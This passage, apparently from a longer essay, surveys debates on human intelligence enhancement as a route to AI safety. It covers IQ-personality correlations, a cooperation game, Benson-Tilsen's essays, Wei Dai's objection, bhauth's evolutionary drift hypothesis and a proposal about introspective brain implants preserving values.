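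The participants also disagreed about whether society could undo a mistake. One pointed out that children of exceptional parents tend to fall back towards the average, so most of the effect would fade in a generation if people stopped selecting. The other answered that the enhanced generation would want children like themselves and would refuse to stop. Their refusal would be a form of goal preservation across generations, and it would be especially hard to overcome if they had become influential enough to solve the alignment problem.

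### Character and intelligence in people alive today

Studies of living people give little evidence that intelligence makes people either cruel or kind. Participants in the superbabies discussion looked up correlations between IQ and personality traits, and most were below 0.3, often below 0.2. With a correlation of 0.25, someone whose IQ is 4 standard deviations above average would be expected to differ from the average by 1 standard deviation in the personality trait. Luchetti, Aschwanden and colleagues (2025) found that agreeableness and extraversion were largely unrelated to cognitive performance, while openness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) were related to several kinds of ability.

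The evidence on addiction points the same way but is weak. The genetic correlation of −0.13 between intelligence and smoking means they share less than 2 per cent of their genetic variation (0.13² = 0.017). Trying a cigarette is also different from becoming addicted to a device that acts directly on the reward system. ADHD, which often involves impulsiveness, has a stronger negative genetic correlation with intelligence, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that this weakened from −0.28 to −0.14 once they allowed for separate links with two of the seven tests.

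More intelligent people tend to commit fewer crimes and to cooperate more in games that reward patience. This doesn't show that enhanced people would be better colleagues, because a selfish person with good foresight would behave the same way. Suppose two players each get 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average.

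| Situation | Cooperating | Cheating at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 3 | 5 |
| Repeated, and the partner never cooperates again after being cheated | 30 | 14 |
| The same, but the player can get 4 a round without a partner | 30 | 41 |

In the second row, a purely selfish player cooperates because cheating brings 5 points now but a total of only about 9 over all the later rounds. Greater intelligence helps the player see this. In the last row, the player has become so capable that losing the partner hardly matters, so the same calculation favours cheating. A correlation between intelligence and cooperation among ordinary people could therefore reverse in people who no longer needed anybody's help.

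Other explanations for the correlations might also fail at higher levels of intelligence. Intelligent people often have well-paid jobs, which give them less reason to steal and more to lose if they are caught. This may not apply to someone whose abilities gave them control over the most powerful technology in the world. Most samples also contain very few people even 4 standard deviations above average, so we can't tell from them whether a weak trend continues, levels off or changes direction.

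### More capable but no wiser

Benson-Tilsen supports human intelligence amplification (HIA), but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) he listed every reason he could think of why it might make an AI disaster more likely. He thinks the list overstates many of them, though some worry him. The list expands on concerns in his *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), which included misalignment among the intuitions behind people's unease.

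Enhancement could make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. This would be disastrous on its own, but not much would go wrong if the child also gained an adult's self-control. IQ tests don't measure wisdom, and it is hard to select for something nobody can measure. Making AI safe may also depend on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. Building more powerful AI may depend on these traits less, so extra intelligence could speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

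Some dangers come from who would choose enhancement first. People who ignore strong warnings against a new technology may also be overconfident or reckless about AI. Parents who use enhancement might pressure their children to join their causes. Enhanced people might spend most of their time with one another and share the same blind spots, while everyone else trusted them too much to object.

Enhancement could change people's values even if no gene altered their motives directly. A child who is far more intelligent than every classmate might grow up lonely, and adults might find it hard to teach that child values or to notice when the child was lying. If the public persecuted enhanced people, some of them might stop caring about the public. A comparison of polygenic scores would not reveal this change, because it would come from how others treated them. Better schools and kinder classmates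 might do more to prevent it than better genetics.

In an earlier essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives his main arguments for increasing human intelligence. One is the reversal test. If making everybody less intelligent wouldn't make the world safer, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably help. He also argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult intellectual tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding.

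The reversal test has a weakness that he acknowledges in the second essay. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so today's level of intelligence may suit today's society without being ideal in itself, and a rapid change in either direction could do harm. As for wisdom, understanding a situation helps a person who wants to act well, but the doctor who understood Huntington's disease better than anyone was still indifferent.

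### Wei Dai's objection

The January essay drew a comment, evidently from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. He estimates that if his IQ is 145, about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is. Yet almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the risk, but that no longer explains their inaction. He concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, may have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, making people more intelligent might create harder problems without helping them choose the right ones to work on.

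Benson-Tilsen replied that the estimate was too high because it assumed that average IQ everywhere matched that of the richest and healthiest countries. The commenter lowered it to around 6 or 7 million, which leaves his argument intact. Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking about the main point. He expected to conclude that enhancement was still very valuable, but that it was also important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise enhanced children in a healthy intellectual culture.

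The objection is strong evidence that intelligence isn't enough, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help. If 2,000 people in the world work seriously on AI risk and half of them are among the 11 million, then about one in 11,000 of the most intelligent people does this work, compared with about one in 8 million of everybody else. Both rates count as "almost none", but the first is roughly 700 times the second. Some of the rest of the 11 million may also have considered the argument and disagreed with it.

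Even so, a higher rate wouldn't settle whether enhancement is a good idea, because the same 11 million people presumably include many of those building more powerful AI. If enhancement multiplied both groups equally, the group building AI would gain more people because it started out larger.

### Human evolution as a precedent

Evolution has already made humans much more intelligent than their ancestors. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and hunger, lust and love for their children evolved because they helped people do so. Humans then invented contraception, and many now choose not to have children and don't feel that they have failed.

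The pseudonymous writer bhauth suggests in *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* that this kind of drift stopped people from becoming more intelligent. In bhauth's account, a mind that develops further needs a longer childhood and moves further from the goals that evolution built in. On this view, evolution stopped increasing intelligence at the point where the extra drift reduced the number of descendants by more than the extra intelligence raised it.

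The main rival explanation is that high intelligence needs very precise genes, which random mutations keep spoiling. Bhauth argues that if this were true, the most intelligent people would have similar minds, all close to one ideal design, but their minds vary a great deal. Some can't picture an object in three dimensions or remember faces, and some experience sounds as colours. This is some evidence against the mutation explanation, but very different minds might still depend on the same precise lower-level foundations. Bhauth rejects this possibility without much argument. The energy a large brain uses and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a big head could also have limited human intelligence, and neither involves values.

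Bhauth also speculates that human brains may adjust to their surroundings, developing for longer where food is plentiful and life is safe. That would produce a one-time rise in intelligence, along with fewer children and more people obsessed with hobbies. Bhauth notes that some rich countries fit this description, but does not claim that the hypothesis is true. Birth rates also fall for more ordinary reasons, such as access to contraception and the cost of housing.

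If the hypothesis were correct, it would undermine one of the ways around Algernon's law, because the hidden drawback of intelligence would be the drift that Yudkowsky and Soares hope to avoid. A safe society with plenty of food would keep the drift from reducing people's chances of survival, but it wouldn't prevent the drift itself.

The precedent is less alarming from the point of view of the people whose minds changed. A woman who chooses not to have children is not acting against her own aims, because she never wanted to maximise her number of descendants. Evolution also had no foresight, and selection could act against a drift in motives only once it reduced reproduction. A researcher could notice much sooner that a colleague had stopped caring about people. But an enhancement programme might have only twenty years to correct its mistakes, whereas evolution had hundreds of thousands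 of years.

### Does introspection make values more stable?

The essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* claims that "value stability scales with introspection". People can observe some of what goes on in their own minds, so they can guide how they change, while an AI's designers struggle to understand what training has produced. Few people now try hard to guide these changes, and those who try know little about how reward works in the brain. Someone with severe depression may want to enjoy things again but have no idea how. The essay predicts that brain implants will provide both the understanding and the means to change.

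The author treats wireheading as one of several mental traps that are hard to escape, along with narcissism and the sunk cost fallacy. Most such traps make people less effective, which limits the harm they can do to others. The author is more concerned about traps that leave a person fully capable, such as caring less about outsiders. An energetic researcher who has lost sympathy for foreigners might help someone take over a government, whereas an electrode patient who presses a button all day is unlikely to take one over.

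The essay proposes that an implant should repeatedly turn its calculations back into ordinary patterns of brain activity so that enhanced people can still observe themselves. They could then feel what the device was doing, much as they feel their own moods. Nobody has built such an implant, and the author admits that its design would depend on discoveries about how neurons learn. The essay also recommends choosing people with long careers of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing them in groups so that no one is isolated.

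The claim about introspection is plausible for changes that people can feel, but less convincing for the changes that caused the most trouble in patients. When a dopamine agonist made a patient want to gamble, a neurologist who had seen similar cases would have helped more than further self-examination. The essay offers no evidence that people who examine themselves more keep their values for longer, although psychologists could test this without enhancing anybody.

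A critic in the comments doubted that stable kindness would be enough, because kindness without a particular commitment to existing people could develop into a theory that the kindest thing is to replace them with new, happier beings. The critic therefore puts more trust in people who keep promises, and doubts that there is any formula for becoming more capable safely.

The author replied that a being that grew out of kindness would probably not kill people to reuse their atoms, since most people don't find being killed kind. The author was about 95 per cent confident that some mathematics of safe self-improvement exists, but saw only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it before superintelligence arrives. The author agreed with the critic about promises, but had no principled way to select people who would keep them and could name only one suitable candidate, Yudkowsky.

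The critic also suggested studying how couples stay in love while both partners change a great deal. The comparison is promising because a good marriage can survive new careers, new beliefs and the arrival of children. But couples usually change together, while an enhanced researcher would have to keep caring about people who had stayed the same and could no longer follow her work.
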